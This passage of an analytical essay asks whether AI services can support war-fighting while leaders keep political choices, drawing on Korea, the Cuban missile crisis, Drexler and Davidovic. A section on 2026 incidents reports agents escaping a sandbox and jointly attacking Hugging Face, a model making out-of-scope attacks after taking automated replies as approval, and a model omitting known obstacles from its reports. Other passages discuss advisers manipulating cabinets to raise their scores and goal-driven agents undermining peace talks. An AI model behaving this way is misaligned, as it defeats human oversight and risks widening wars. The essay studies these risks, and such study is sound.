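A better forecast can therefore reverse the decision. A leader who puts L at 10 should stay within the limits if the risk is 5% and widen the war if it is 1%. But the leader cannot get L from a forecast of what B will do. An AI might estimate that a general war would kill two million people, which would help the leader think about L, but the leader would still have to judge how many deaths the island is worth.

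The example also shows when a difference in values would not change the decision. Suppose one minister sets L at 10 and another at 20. If the risk is 5% they both oppose widening, and if it is 1% they both support it. They disagree only when the risk is between 1.5% and 3%. If general war means nuclear war, most people would set L in the thousands and reject widening at either 5% or 1% without settling the exact figure. So every decision to widen a war depends on some value of L, but people will argue about that value only when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

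The calculation also treats the probabilities as known. Smoke's definition gives a reason to doubt that they ever are, and there is no long record of similar wars from which to estimate them. If forecasters can say only that the risk is between 1% and 5%, a leader with an L of 10 gets opposite answers at 1% and 5%, and is exactly indifferent at the midpoint, 3%. More arithmetic can't settle how cautious she should be, so she has to decide that herself.

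Real leaders rarely write down a value for L, but they do face this trade-off. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes President Joe Biden as committed to helping Ukraine repel Russia's invasion and determined to avoid a war between NATO and Russia, which he feared could become a third world war. These goals often conflicted, and together they set the limits of American strategy. Intelligence could help Biden estimate how Russia would respond to a new weapon, but he still had to decide how much additional danger Ukraine's defence was worth.

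### Truman and MacArthur

The American dispute over Korea in 1950–51 is a good test of how far people can separate facts from values. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) reports that when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American leaders suspected that the Soviet-led bloc was testing their resolve and might be preparing other invasions. President Harry Truman therefore thought that more was at stake than South Korea. In September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, landed at Inchon and cut the North Korean army in two. The aim then grew from rescuing the South to uniting the country. According to the chronology in UC San Diego's *Limited War Korea*, Truman allowed MacArthur to advance through North Korea unless the Chinese resisted, and the UN endorsed unifying Korea in October.

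The worst mistake of that autumn was factual, and the two men largely shared it. On Wake Island in October, MacArthur told Truman that China was very unlikely to intervene. China attacked in force at the end of November and drove the UN forces back across the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. RAND researchers, who treat the case as inadvertent escalation, cite later research in Chinese records suggesting that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, not the approach to the Yalu, as historians had long assumed. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had failed to understand. With a better forecast, either man might have chosen differently with the same priorities.

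After the Chinese attack, Truman and MacArthur disagreed about whether to carry the war into China. MacArthur wanted to blockade the Chinese coast, bomb Chinese industry and use Nationalist Chinese troops from Taiwan. Truman refused and sought a settlement near the old dividing line. In March 1951 MacArthur spoiled a planned peace initiative by issuing his own public threat to China, and in April a congressman read out a letter from MacArthur criticising the policy. Truman dismissed him on 11 April.

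Much of this was a disagreement about facts. MacArthur thought his measures would defeat China, while the head of the US Air Force told the Senate that his force was too small to bomb China effectively without leaving the United States weak elsewhere. MacArthur also believed that the Soviet Union would decide whether to start a general war based on its own estimate of relative strength, whatever the United States did in Korea. Truman's advisers gave more weight to the alliance that the Soviet Union and China had signed in February 1950. These questions had answers, though nobody in Washington could be sure of them. In the worked example, they correspond to disagreements about the 80% and the 5%.

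They also disagreed about what was worth risking. MacArthur told Congress that the object of war was victory, "not prolonged indecision". Truman said he was trying to prevent a third world war. He would accept a divided Korea to avoid adding to the danger in Europe, whereas MacArthur would accept more danger to end a stalemate that was killing soldiers every week. Even if both men had known exactly how large the danger was, they would still have had to decide how much of it a united Korea would justify.

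Some of Truman and MacArthur's arguments mixed predictions with value judgments. In the letter that the congressman read out, MacArthur claimed that if the West lost to communism in Asia, the fall of Europe was inevitable. This was a prediction, though it sounds like a ranking of Asia above Europe. If it had been true, Truman could have put Europe first and still agreed with MacArthur. People often let what they want affect what they expect, so a forecasting service with no stake in the outcome could help by giving both sides the same probabilities. They could then see how much of their disagreement remained, though nobody can say how much would have remained in 1951.

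At the Senate hearings after MacArthur's dismissal, a senator asked him about the defence of Western Europe, and he replied that his responsibilities had been in the Pacific. Moltke had taken a similar view of Russia in 1870. An officer or a machine with a limited task may leave whatever lies outside that task out of L.

### From value to authority

Even if somebody has to set L, it does not follow that a human principal must. MacArthur was as human as Truman and had values of his own. Truman dismissed him on the grounds that military commanders must follow policies issued to them in the way the laws and the Constitution provide, without claiming that his own values were wiser. Truman's right to decide came from his office, so the argument needs a further premise explaining why holding such an office matters and why a machine could not hold it.

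One possible premise is that a decision that puts a whole people at risk is legitimate only if it comes from someone they have authorised by a procedure they accept. This explains why MacArthur would not have been entitled to bomb China even if he had been right about the Soviet Union. It also rules out an AI that decides to widen a war without anyone's permission, but it does not obviously rule out an AI that a parliament has authorised by law. To exclude that, defenders of the authority claim have to say that some powers are not transferable. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that a legislature may not pass the power of making laws to anyone else, because the people entrusted that power to it. The same could plausibly hold for decisions about war, but this is contested in political philosophy, and people who agree that the decision is a value judgment may still reject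 it.

Another possible reason is accountability. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that reliance on AI could spread responsibility so widely that, in effect, no one is responsible. Voters can punish a government. In 1952, with the war in Korea still unresolved, Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency after pledging to go there. Switching off an AI that chose badly would hardly satisfy people who want someone to answer for the war. But voters could still punish a president who let an AI make the choice. Accountability therefore requires a person who answers for the decision, and it takes a further argument to show that this person must also make it.

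Another argument is that the people who may have to fight, lose their homes or die should decide whether to run the risk. An AI would bear none of this in the way they would. This is the most direct reason for excluding machines, but it also raises a problem for human leaders, whose decisions can endanger people they don't represent. Koreans suffered most of the deaths in the Korean War and had no vote in American elections. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington because a wider war would have endangered Britain too. In the island example, the people of C might suffer most from A's decision. Applied strictly, the principle would give them a vote in A's cabinet, which no government would accept.

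These reasons are stronger together than alone. When people will bear much of the harm of a war, it is reasonable to require that only officials they can remove may decide to widen it. This is a fairly good case for human control in a democracy, but a much weaker one under a dictator who faces no election and will spend the war in a bunker. Defenders of human control could say that a dictator still depends on generals and ministers who may refuse an order, and that handing the decision to a machine would weaken even this check. That argument supports restraining the dictator's power, but it does not show that the dictator has a right to decide.

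### Could an AI learn what a leader would risk?

An AI might also learn L from people. Suppose a president, given the odds in the worked example, refused to widen a war when the added risk was 5% but agreed when it was 1%. If she is consistent, her L lies between 6 and 30. More choices, real or hypothetical, would narrow the range. The AI would then be predicting her judgment, just as it predicts the enemy's next move. Forecasts about the president might therefore supply L, even though forecasts about B's navy cannot.

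The main reply is that predicting a preference does not confer authority to act on it. A man who knows how his wife will vote still can't cast her ballot for her. Even if pollsters could predict an election perfectly, the country would still have to hold it, because voting gives the winner authority as well as revealing what people want. It also lets voters change their minds until the last moment. Likewise, a president who orders an attack takes responsibility for it and has the chance to refuse. If an AI acted on a correct prediction of her order, she would not have taken responsibility or had that chance.

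Medicine offers a partial counterexample. When a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives try to work out what he would have wanted, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a statistical tool to help predict it. The predicted preference guides treatment because the law or the patient has given someone the power to decide on that basis, and if the patient wakes up, the doctors ask him. Similarly, a government could authorise an AI in advance to act on its predicted wishes if it loses contact with its forces, but it doesn't need this arrangement while the president is available to decide.

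Learning L would also be difficult in practice. RAND researchers observe that leaders often cannot know how they would respond to an attack until they face it, because the relevant beliefs do not yet exist. If A's president has never considered what C is worth to her, an AI has no settled preference to discover. The president, the cabinet, the public and the soldiers may also have different values of L, and choosing among them or averaging them is a political decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries of an AI-equipped force to attack its judgment with disinformation, and if A's system learned L from opinion polls, B would try to influence the polls.

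An estimate of L could still be useful as advice. Before the president orders an attack on B's ports, an AI could point out that, with a 5% risk of general war, her order makes sense only if such a war would be less than six times as bad as winning the island would be good. If she doesn't believe that, she should reconsider the order or explain why she distrusts the forecast.

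## How could an AI help fight a war without lasting goals of its own?

A president might ask an AI what her order assumes about how bad a general war would be. The AI's job ends once she has read the answer. Drexler thinks people can break much larger planning tasks into jobs like this, with the AI supplying options and a leader choosing among them.

### Options in place of decisions

An AI system that lists options for leaders to choose from needs information only about what they count as costs and benefits. To pick the best option itself, it would also need a complete ranking of outcomes, which economists call a utility function. The Pareto criteria that Drexler recommends don't require such a ranking, because they rule out an option only when another is better in some respect and worse in none. A minister who has never decided how many sailors' lives a month's food is worth can still agree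 that fewer deaths and more food are both improvements.

Drexler models this kind of planning on engineering design. One component talks with the client in ordinary language and turns the conversation into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into technical specifications, which the client can correct. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, including constraints so obvious that nobody stated them. Other systems screen the results before anyone builds anything. Drexler says human engineers already organise their work in much this way.

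A military staff could use the same arrangement. "Keep the island supplied without starting a general war" is a rough concept, while tonnes of food per day and a list of permitted weapons are specifications. The analogy is weakest for simulation, because engineers know the physical laws that govern a bridge, but planners have to guess how B will respond to a convoy.

Drexler concedes that such a system has all the abilities that alarm people about advanced AI, since it models the outside world, makes plans and talks to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worried that a system with these abilities could recruit people as its unwitting tools. Drexler answers that no component has the task of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world. He adds that developers select components for efficiency, so any effort a component spends outside its task counts against it.

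### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

An AI adviser can still manipulate a leader who keeps the final choice. Drexler argues that the danger depends on how developers score the adviser. If they score it by what happens after it gives advice, getting that advice accepted becomes part of the task it is scored on.

Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans to A's cabinet. Plan X would be worth 10 if the cabinet adopted it, but the chance of that is only 30%. Plan Y would be worth 7 and has an 80% chance of acceptance. A plan that the cabinet rejects is worth nothing. Developers could score the adviser in either of two ways:

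- by results, multiplying each plan's value by its chance of acceptance: 3.0 for X and 5.6 for Y
- by value if adopted: 10 for X and 7 for Y

If developers score the adviser by results, it will recommend Y, and the cabinet may never hear of the better plan, X. The adviser could also raise its score by changing the cabinet's mind. If playing down the likely casualties raised X's chance of acceptance to 60%, X would score 6.0 and overtake Y. Each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.10 to X's score, whether the adviser's argument is sound or false.

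If developers score advice by its value if adopted, the adviser will recommend X and score 10 whether the chance of acceptance is 30% or 90%. It gains nothing by exaggerating or by changing its advice to suit the cabinet's mood. In Drexler's terms, the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how likely the action is.

The adviser's incentives depend on how developers score the plans that the cabinet rejects. Nobody can observe what those plans would have achieved, but scoring only the plans that went ahead brings back the incentive to manipulate. Suppose plan X is worth 16 in calm weather and 4 in storms, and the two are equally likely. If the cabinet always adopts X, the adviser's average score is 10. If the adviser frightens the cabinet off X whenever a storm is coming, only the calm cases count and its average rises to 16, although the country loses the 4 it would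 have gained in each storm. Developers can prevent this by using a simulation to estimate what every recommendation would have achieved, including the rejected ones, but the adviser's honesty then depends partly on the quality of the simulation.

This way of scoring also can't correct a badly chosen measure of value. If the measure is tonnes of food landed on the island, a plan to surrender the island might score very well, because B would then let the food ships through. Drexler accepts that avoiding such perverse plans depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed, which is a separate problem from manipulation.

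He also expects competition among developers to favour advisers that appeal to their clients, much as false news stories can attract more attention than true ones. A defence ministry that let ministers choose their favourite system would also be rewarding persuasion. A list can steer leaders by what it leaves out, even if everything on it is true.

### A blockade, step by step

Suppose B blockades the island instead of invading it, surrounding it with warships and turning merchant vessels back. Neither side has fired a shot. A's cabinet orders its AI services to keep the island supplied with food and fuel. The services may shoot only at weapons already heading for A's ships or aircraft, may not operate outside the island's waters and the convoy route, and may not attack B's territory. The order expires after 14 days.

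Several services divide the work. One forecasts where B's patrols will be, another chooses routes for the convoys, and a third assigns their escorts. A monitoring service compares events with the assumptions behind the order, one of which is that B turns ships back without firing. None of these tasks requires a view on why A cares about the island.

On the sixth day, a missile from B's coast sinks a freighter sailing under C's flag. The monitoring service reports the sinking because it contradicts an assumption that the cabinet's staff had listed. If they had not listed it, the service would need a general model of what worries people to recognize that the sinking was worth reporting. Drexler expects such models to predict concern more reliably than approval. He suggests that a system that predicts concern but is unsure of approval should ask someone, and that developers can use the answers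 to train it to ask less often.

The services cancel the convoy due to leave that night because they had planned its route on the assumption that the opponent would not shoot. Ships already at sea can still shoot down incoming missiles, because the cabinet agreed to that beforehand. That agreement is a conditional plan, a response that a principal authorises in advance for stated circumstances. The plan does not cover attacking the battery that fired the missile, even if an AI located it within seconds and a strike would make military sense.

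Meanwhile the planning services prepare options for the cabinet, with estimates for the coming month.

| Option | Share of normal supplies delivered | Expected deaths | Added risk of general war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the convoys and seek talks | 10% | 20 | 1% |
| Supply the island by air | 40% | 50 | 2% |
| Resume convoys with the same escort | 50% | 200 | 4% |
| Resume convoys with a stronger escort | 70% | 150 | 3% |
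| Destroy the missile battery, then resume convoys | 85% | 400 | 8% |

Pareto criteria rule out only the convoys with the same escort, which do worse than those with a stronger escort on supplies, deaths and risk. Among the remaining options, more supplies always come with more deaths and more risk. For example, the stronger escort would deliver another 30% of normal supplies compared with the airlift, but with 100 more deaths and one percentage point more risk. The services can recheck these figures, but the cabinet has to decide whether the extra supplies justify the added deaths and risk.

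Pareto criteria usually remove fewer options as more criteria are added. If the cabinet also counted the warships that a stronger escort would take from other duties, the weaker escort would be better on that criterion and would return to the list. Uncertainty has a similar effect. If planners can say only that the stronger escort would mean between 50 and 300 deaths, they can't be sure that it beats the weaker one. With a hundred plans and a dozen criteria, nearly every plan might stay on the list. Someone would then have to shorten it, which would mean doing some of the weighing that Drexler wants to leave to the leaders.

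The cabinet chooses the airlift and opens talks with B through C. Its new order is to fly in supplies for ten days, keep the convoys ready in port and fire only to defend aircraft and ships. The old order lapses, and no component has a reason to resist the change, because none is still scored on whether the convoys sail.

Drexler distinguishes people who take part in AI research from those who guide it by setting objectives and those who monitor it for danger. In the blockade the cabinet guides and military officers monitor, but nobody has to approve each turn of a ship. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow research down, but he limits this claim to basic research, which has no direct effects on the world. In the blockade, A gives up a night's supplies by being cautious, and in a faster fight it might lose much more.

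### The same crisis with a lasting aim

Now suppose A had given the whole operation to one agent with the lasting goal of keeping the island in A's hands. The sinking of the freighter would change the agent's calculations but not end its task. The agent would compare a strike on the battery with the alternatives using its own ranking of outcomes. If the strike ranked highest, the agent would carry it out unless A had forbidden it.

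The agent might also have prepared for the crisis before the blockade began, by moving fuel to the island and stationing submarines near B's coast without being asked. Such preparations are probably the best argument for lasting goals, since AI services would have made them only on request. But a government can request a review of threats to the island every month, each one a bounded task, and then order whatever preparations it thinks worthwhile.

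The two designs differ most when the government changes its mind. Suppose the talks produce an offer in which A gives up the island and B guarantees the safety of A's shipping. The cabinet may welcome this if it was fighting for the shipping, but the agreement would defeat the agent's aim. The agent would serve that aim better if the talks failed, and it controls the convoys and much of what the cabinet knows about the fighting. One convoy sent at the wrong moment might end the talks. The service that plans convoy routes has no such incentive, because its score does not depend on who holds the island.

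Someone who favours agents could reply that A chose the wrong aim. An agent that aimed to make A secure might support the agreement. But A would have to describe correctly, in advance, what its security requires, including requirements its leaders would discover only in a crisis.

A could instead build an agent that keeps its aim but drops it whenever the government tells it to. This would be safer and comes close to the services model. If the agent also does nothing to influence what the government says, the main remaining difference is that the agent carries on until someone stops it, whereas a service stops unless someone renews its task.

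This matters when communications fail or the cabinet is busy with another emergency. Stopping is not always safer, since an order that expired during an attack could leave ships undefended. A sensible order would therefore specify how to wind down the operation, perhaps by allowing ships to defend themselves until they reach port.

### When one task lasts for months

The blockade orders lasted two weeks or less, but a campaign may last six months and require a system to set many intermediate aims, remember what has happened and revise its plans without asking. Such a system might behave much like an agent with a lasting goal, even though it was only doing what someone had asked.

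Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, examines military agents that use a large language model. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents she describes would combine data from many sensors and help manage a battle. They would plan their steps, use tools such as databases and drones, check the results and continue until they achieved the goal.

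In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors. If a new aircraft appeared on radar, it could reorder these without waiting for a person to rewrite the list, and if it lost communications, it might replace some of them. It would also decide when to consult a person. Davidovic points out that even if programmers had written explicit rules about this, the language model would have to interpret them.

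All these sub-goals come from the commander's order, so formally the agent has no aims of its own. But an order to maintain something has no natural end. An expiry date would give it one, though until then an observer might not be able to tell the agent from one with a lasting aim. Halfway through a six-month campaign, both would be protecting their access to satellites, saving fuel and working around obstacles. Soares's argument that skill at long tasks goes together with something like wanting is strongest here.

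Memory makes it harder to distinguish narrow goals from lasting ones. A program that waits for a command, returns a result and goes back to its earlier state clearly has a narrow goal. Once it remembers things between commands, its users can no longer tell from the latest command alone what it will try to do. Davidovic imagines an agent that has marked an area as low-threat and then detects a radar pattern like one that preceded an earlier ambush. It raises its threat estimate, as a good officer might. But the same order can now lead to different behaviour in situations that look identical to the commander, who may not know whether the agent has noticed something or made a mistake.

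A could erase the memory after every task, but its system would then have to relearn B's habits, while B's officers would still remember A's. It would be better to keep what the system has learned about B and discard its old priorities, though the two are not always easy to separate. A note that B's patrols turn north at dusk records a fact about B, but a note that the harbour is "critical" may preserve a priority from an expired order. A note that A's duty officers usually approve requests after midnight is also factual, but an agent could use it to get its requests approved. Staff could check the notes before renewing a task, if there were few enough to read.

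A could also shorten the tasks by dividing a 26-week campaign into 13 fortnightly orders. The drawback is that some good moves pay off only later. Suppose one plan delivers 100 units of supplies this fortnight and leaves two convoy ships afloat, while another delivers 80 units and leaves six. A system scored only on this fortnight's supplies would choose the first plan. But the order could also give w points for each surviving ship, which makes the scores:

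- first plan: 100 + 2w
- second plan: 80 + 6w

The second plan is better whenever w is above 5. Control engineers do something similar for machines that repeatedly plan over a short period, by assigning a value to the state at the end of each period.

An agent with a six-month aim would work out w for itself, but under the services model someone has to supply it. A forecasting service could provide much of the basis for w by estimating how many more units a ship would carry during the rest of the campaign. If the estimate were 10, w would also be 10, provided that the cabinet expected the campaign to continue and valued later supplies as much as present ones. If the cabinet was about to sign a peace agreement, w might be close to zero. The cabinet is more likely than the agent to know whether an agreement is near, so the services model may have an advantage for this judgment.

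But a real campaign would need many values like w, because an operation might use up missiles, reveal a secret intelligence source or damage relations with C. If the order assigns no value to the secret source, a system might expose it to save one minor convoy. An agent with a lasting aim would have a reason to protect the source for later use, but only as far as this helped its aim. Dividing a campaign into short tasks therefore works best when staff can identify most of what the next task will need.

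### Flexible orders and fixed limits

Davidovic objects to these agents because they take initiative and interpretation away from people, not because they might acquire lasting goals. She argues that human judgment would then no longer explain why one target was struck rather than another. She thinks nobody can justify using them to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations under present or foreseeable conditions. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, stronger oversight and some controls that no language model has to interpret.

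Her argument raises a problem for the services model. In an open-world conflict, leaders need to assign new tasks quickly, including ones no programmer foresaw. Davidovic describes a commander who learns during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks the system to work out which. Older systems could not have done this, because programmers had to specify their goals beforehand. A language-model agent can, because it interprets ordinary speech, but it can also interpret an existing order in a way the commander did not intend.

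Armed forces want this flexibility. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic quotes the unit's request for language that "expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The cabinet's order in the blockade contained much the same information. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, so for now the best evidence about whether the agents respect their limits comes from civilian developers and testers.

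### Agents that exceeded their orders in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in its own isolated computing environment (sandbox).

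The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the researchers simulated every action in these pre-release tests and turned off the safeguards that normally block this activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope.

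Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the earlier models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Drexler's suggestion that systems should consult people when they are unsure therefore protects A only if the AI waits for an answer from someone entitled to give one. In the blockade, an AI might ask whether it could strike B's missile battery, receive only an automatic acknowledgement, and treat that as approval.

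These figures don't measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. AISI had turned off safeguards that OpenAI normally keeps on, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, since a model can commit fewer violations overall but more of one kind.

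Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, saying it was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

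OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. But the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions would be serious in the blockade, where the cabinet might renew the airlift without knowing that the aircraft were running short of fuel.

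### What the incidents mean for the sufficiency claim

The incidents do not show that the agents had lasting goals, because a system can exceed its authority to complete a task someone gave it. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI announced in July 2026 that every model it had tested at least sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, by which it meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal.

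This weakens Drexler's argument that selection for efficiency will keep components to their tasks. Such selection may well discourage effort that contributes nothing to the task, but it will also favour a prohibited shortcut when that is the most efficient way to finish, unless developers notice the violation and penalise it. Developers therefore have to enforce the limits on an AI's task in training as well as state them in its instructions.

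In the attack on Hugging Face, agents in separate sandboxes worked together for days. This matters for Drexler's proposal to use some AI systems to monitor others, because he argues that deceptive collusion between systems would require peculiar and fragile conditions. The agents were not supervising one another, so their cooperation doesn't prove that a monitor would collude with the systems it watches. But it is a good reason for A to use a different model as the monitor and to restrict its contact with those systems.

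The incidents undermine the premise that only bounded tasks remain once leaders have made the political choices, because an AI can exceed the bounds of its orders. If A told an AI to enter B's naval network and it attacked a company in C on the way, A would have widened the conflict without anyone in its cabinet choosing to. But the incidents give no reason to think that agents with lasting goals would respect their limits better, since developers might build such agents from the same language models as the services.

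Such failures would have to be very rare. Suppose a system exceeds its authority in one task out of a hundred, and each failure is independent of the others. Over 300 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a long war would involve far more than 300 tasks. Most failures might do little harm, but one attack on the wrong country could bring it into the war.

A therefore needs limits that work even when a model misreads or ignores its orders. The service that plans convoy routes should have no connection to missile launchers. A system's access to ships and data can end on the expiry date whether or not the model cooperates. OpenAI applied such a limit when it cut its models off from the internet during training. But Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to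 oversee.

Some military tasks are also easier to contain than others. An AI that prepares options for a cabinet needs information but no control over weapons. An air-defence system does need to control weapons, but engineers can restrict where and at what it fires. An AI operating inside B's computer networks is much harder to contain, because its task is to get past barriers and A may be unable to reach it once it has. On the evidence from 2026, the sufficiency claim is therefore most plausible for planning and advice, and least plausible for long offensive operations in which nobody can reliably stop the system.

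## Can leaders set the limits when political choices arise throughout a war?

An AI that never exceeded its orders could still widen a war, because nobody can list in advance every act that an opponent would treat as crossing a limit. The services argument depends on leaders being able to settle the political questions and hand over the rest as military tasks. But the choice of a target, a convoy's route or the hour at which a patrol sets out may turn out to be political, and whoever makes the choice may not know it. Clausewitz thought that politics did not extend to sending out patrols. If he was wrong, or if nuclear weapons have made him wrong, no cabinet can make all the decisions that should be its own under the authority claim.

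### A rule for submarines

Rules of engagement are orders about when and how armed forces may use force. In October 1962 the United States put a naval blockade, which it called a quarantine, around Cuba to stop the Soviet Union from delivering more weapons. The US Navy issued a procedure for getting Soviet submarines in the area to surface and identify themselves, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published. An American ship that found a submerged submarine would drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal, and the submarine was then supposed to surface on an easterly course.

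The rule is clear, but it does not cover a submarine that stays submerged. According to the National Security Archive's transcript of a White House meeting on 24 October, an aide, Kenneth O'Donnell, raised this case, and President John F. Kennedy asked when the Navy would attack. Kennedy wanted to wait because he did not want a submarine to be the first Soviet vessel his forces attacked. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, replied that waiting would be extremely dangerous, since American sonar might not find a submarine before it came within torpedo range. He doubted that the Navy could protect its ships "if we restrict the commander on the site in any way". Kennedy told them to proceed, which left much of the decision about when to attack to an officer at sea.

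A longer rule would have closed this gap but left others. The Navy could have ordered its captains to attack after 30 minutes, but a submarine might stay down because of a mechanical fault, or surface with its torpedo tubes pointing at a destroyer. If the right response depended on only ten yes-or-no facts about the encounter, a complete rule would have to cover 1,024 combinations. It would still omit any fact its drafters had not thought of. Drawing on his service as a naval officer, Hayes (1989) concluded in *Naval Rules of Engagement* that such rules provide a framework, while other factors play a significant part in the decision to use force.

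### What Washington did not know about B-59

Kennedy and McNamara supervised the quarantine closely. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon on 23 October to forbid depth-charge attacks on submarines. After talking to McNamara, he allowed only practice charges, which were unlikely to do damage. The next morning he asked what kind of ship would make the first interception. But McNamara told him the fleet would undoubtedly keep radio silence, so for much of that day neither government would know where the American ships were.

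The Americans also did not know that the submarines were carrying nuclear torpedoes. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that each of the four submarines sent to establish a base in Cuba had one about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet instructions also had gaps. The captains had oral orders to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, but on the submarine B-130 the officer guarding the weapon told his captain that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

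Washington sent the signalling procedure to Moscow, but it may never have reached the submarine crews. According to a National Security Archive chronology, the submarines received it on 25 October, but a later announcement reproduced on the Cold War Veterans Blog (2012) says the commanders denied this in interviews.

On the afternoon of 27 October the destroyer Beale dropped practice charges near the submarine B-59, and half an hour later the Cony dropped five hand grenades. B-59's crew at first thought they were under attack. That evening the submarine had to surface to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire that went past the boat (National Security Archive, 2022). The signalling procedure covered only submerged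 submarines, so it gave the pilots no guidance about one that had surfaced.

According to other submariners, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had started and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the ladder below him. Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo crew.

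The evidence for this order is mixed. None of the men who described it was on the conning tower, and Arkhipov avoided the subject of nuclear weapons in his talk. Vadim Orlov, a communications officer, placed Savitsky's outburst earlier, while the charges were exploding around the submerged boat. Burr and Blanton wrote in 2002 that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Whichever account is right, American crews were harassing a submarine that nobody in their chain of command knew was nuclear-armed. An AI running the search would have had the same orders and would not have known this either.

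### Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces

Even a perfectly executed plan can have this effect. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the political scientist Barry Posen asked how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might become nuclear without either side choosing that. He looked at the seas north of Norway, where NATO would want to sink Soviet attack submarines to protect its Atlantic shipping, but where the Soviet Union also kept many of its missile submarines. As NATO sank submarines, Soviet leaders might see their ability to retaliate disappearing. They might then loosen their control over the remaining weapons, or use some before they lost them.

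Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extends the argument to land and air warfare. Bombers that attack air-defence radars to clear a path to a bridge, for example, may also blind the system that warns of a nuclear strike. He argues that leaders may miss the danger because armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans, commanders in the middle of a war know little about what is happening, and one side's defensive steps can look to the other like preparations for something worse.

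In the RAND researchers' example, NATO's use of cruise missiles in Bosnia was misunderstood, and NATO might have cleared this up by explaining why it chose them. The danger Posen describes is harder to resolve by explanation, because the opponent really is losing its nuclear forces, whatever the attacker intended.

Suppose B has 24 submarines, of which six carry nuclear missiles, and A's sonar cannot distinguish the two kinds. A's cabinet orders its AI services to sink any of B's submarines that come near the convoy route. If they sink eight at random, they will on average destroy two of the six missile submarines, with only about a 6% chance of destroying none. Each sinking is within the order, so a system that checked them one at a time would find nothing to report, even though B is alarmed by its total losses.

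But planners can foresee this hazard. Posen wrote so that leaders could recognise these pressures and guard against them. A's cabinet could require a report after the second sinking, or keep its forces out of certain waters, though B's attack submarines could then shelter there too. In 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that openly included attacks on Soviet missile submarines, so by then leaders could at least debate whether to accept the danger. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought the war that Posen analysed, so his account remains an inference from their plans and forces.

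### Choosing targets for North Vietnam

Leaders could try to deal with gaps in their orders by making the detailed choices themselves. President Lyndon Johnson did this in Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. He and a few advisers chose many of the targets, often at Tuesday lunches that no military officer regularly attended for most of the campaign. They kept bombers away from a strip along the Chinese border and restricted attacks around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. Johnson remembered how China had entered the Korean War and wanted to keep it out of this one.

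In that respect the campaign went as he hoped. China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam but no army to fight the Americans. The restrictions probably helped, though nobody can prove they were the reason. The bombing failed in its other purpose of making North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy and received weapons from China and the Soviet Union, and the southern guerrillas needed few supplies from outside. McNamara told a Senate subcommittee in August 1967 that no acceptable bombing campaign would stop the flow of supplies to the South.

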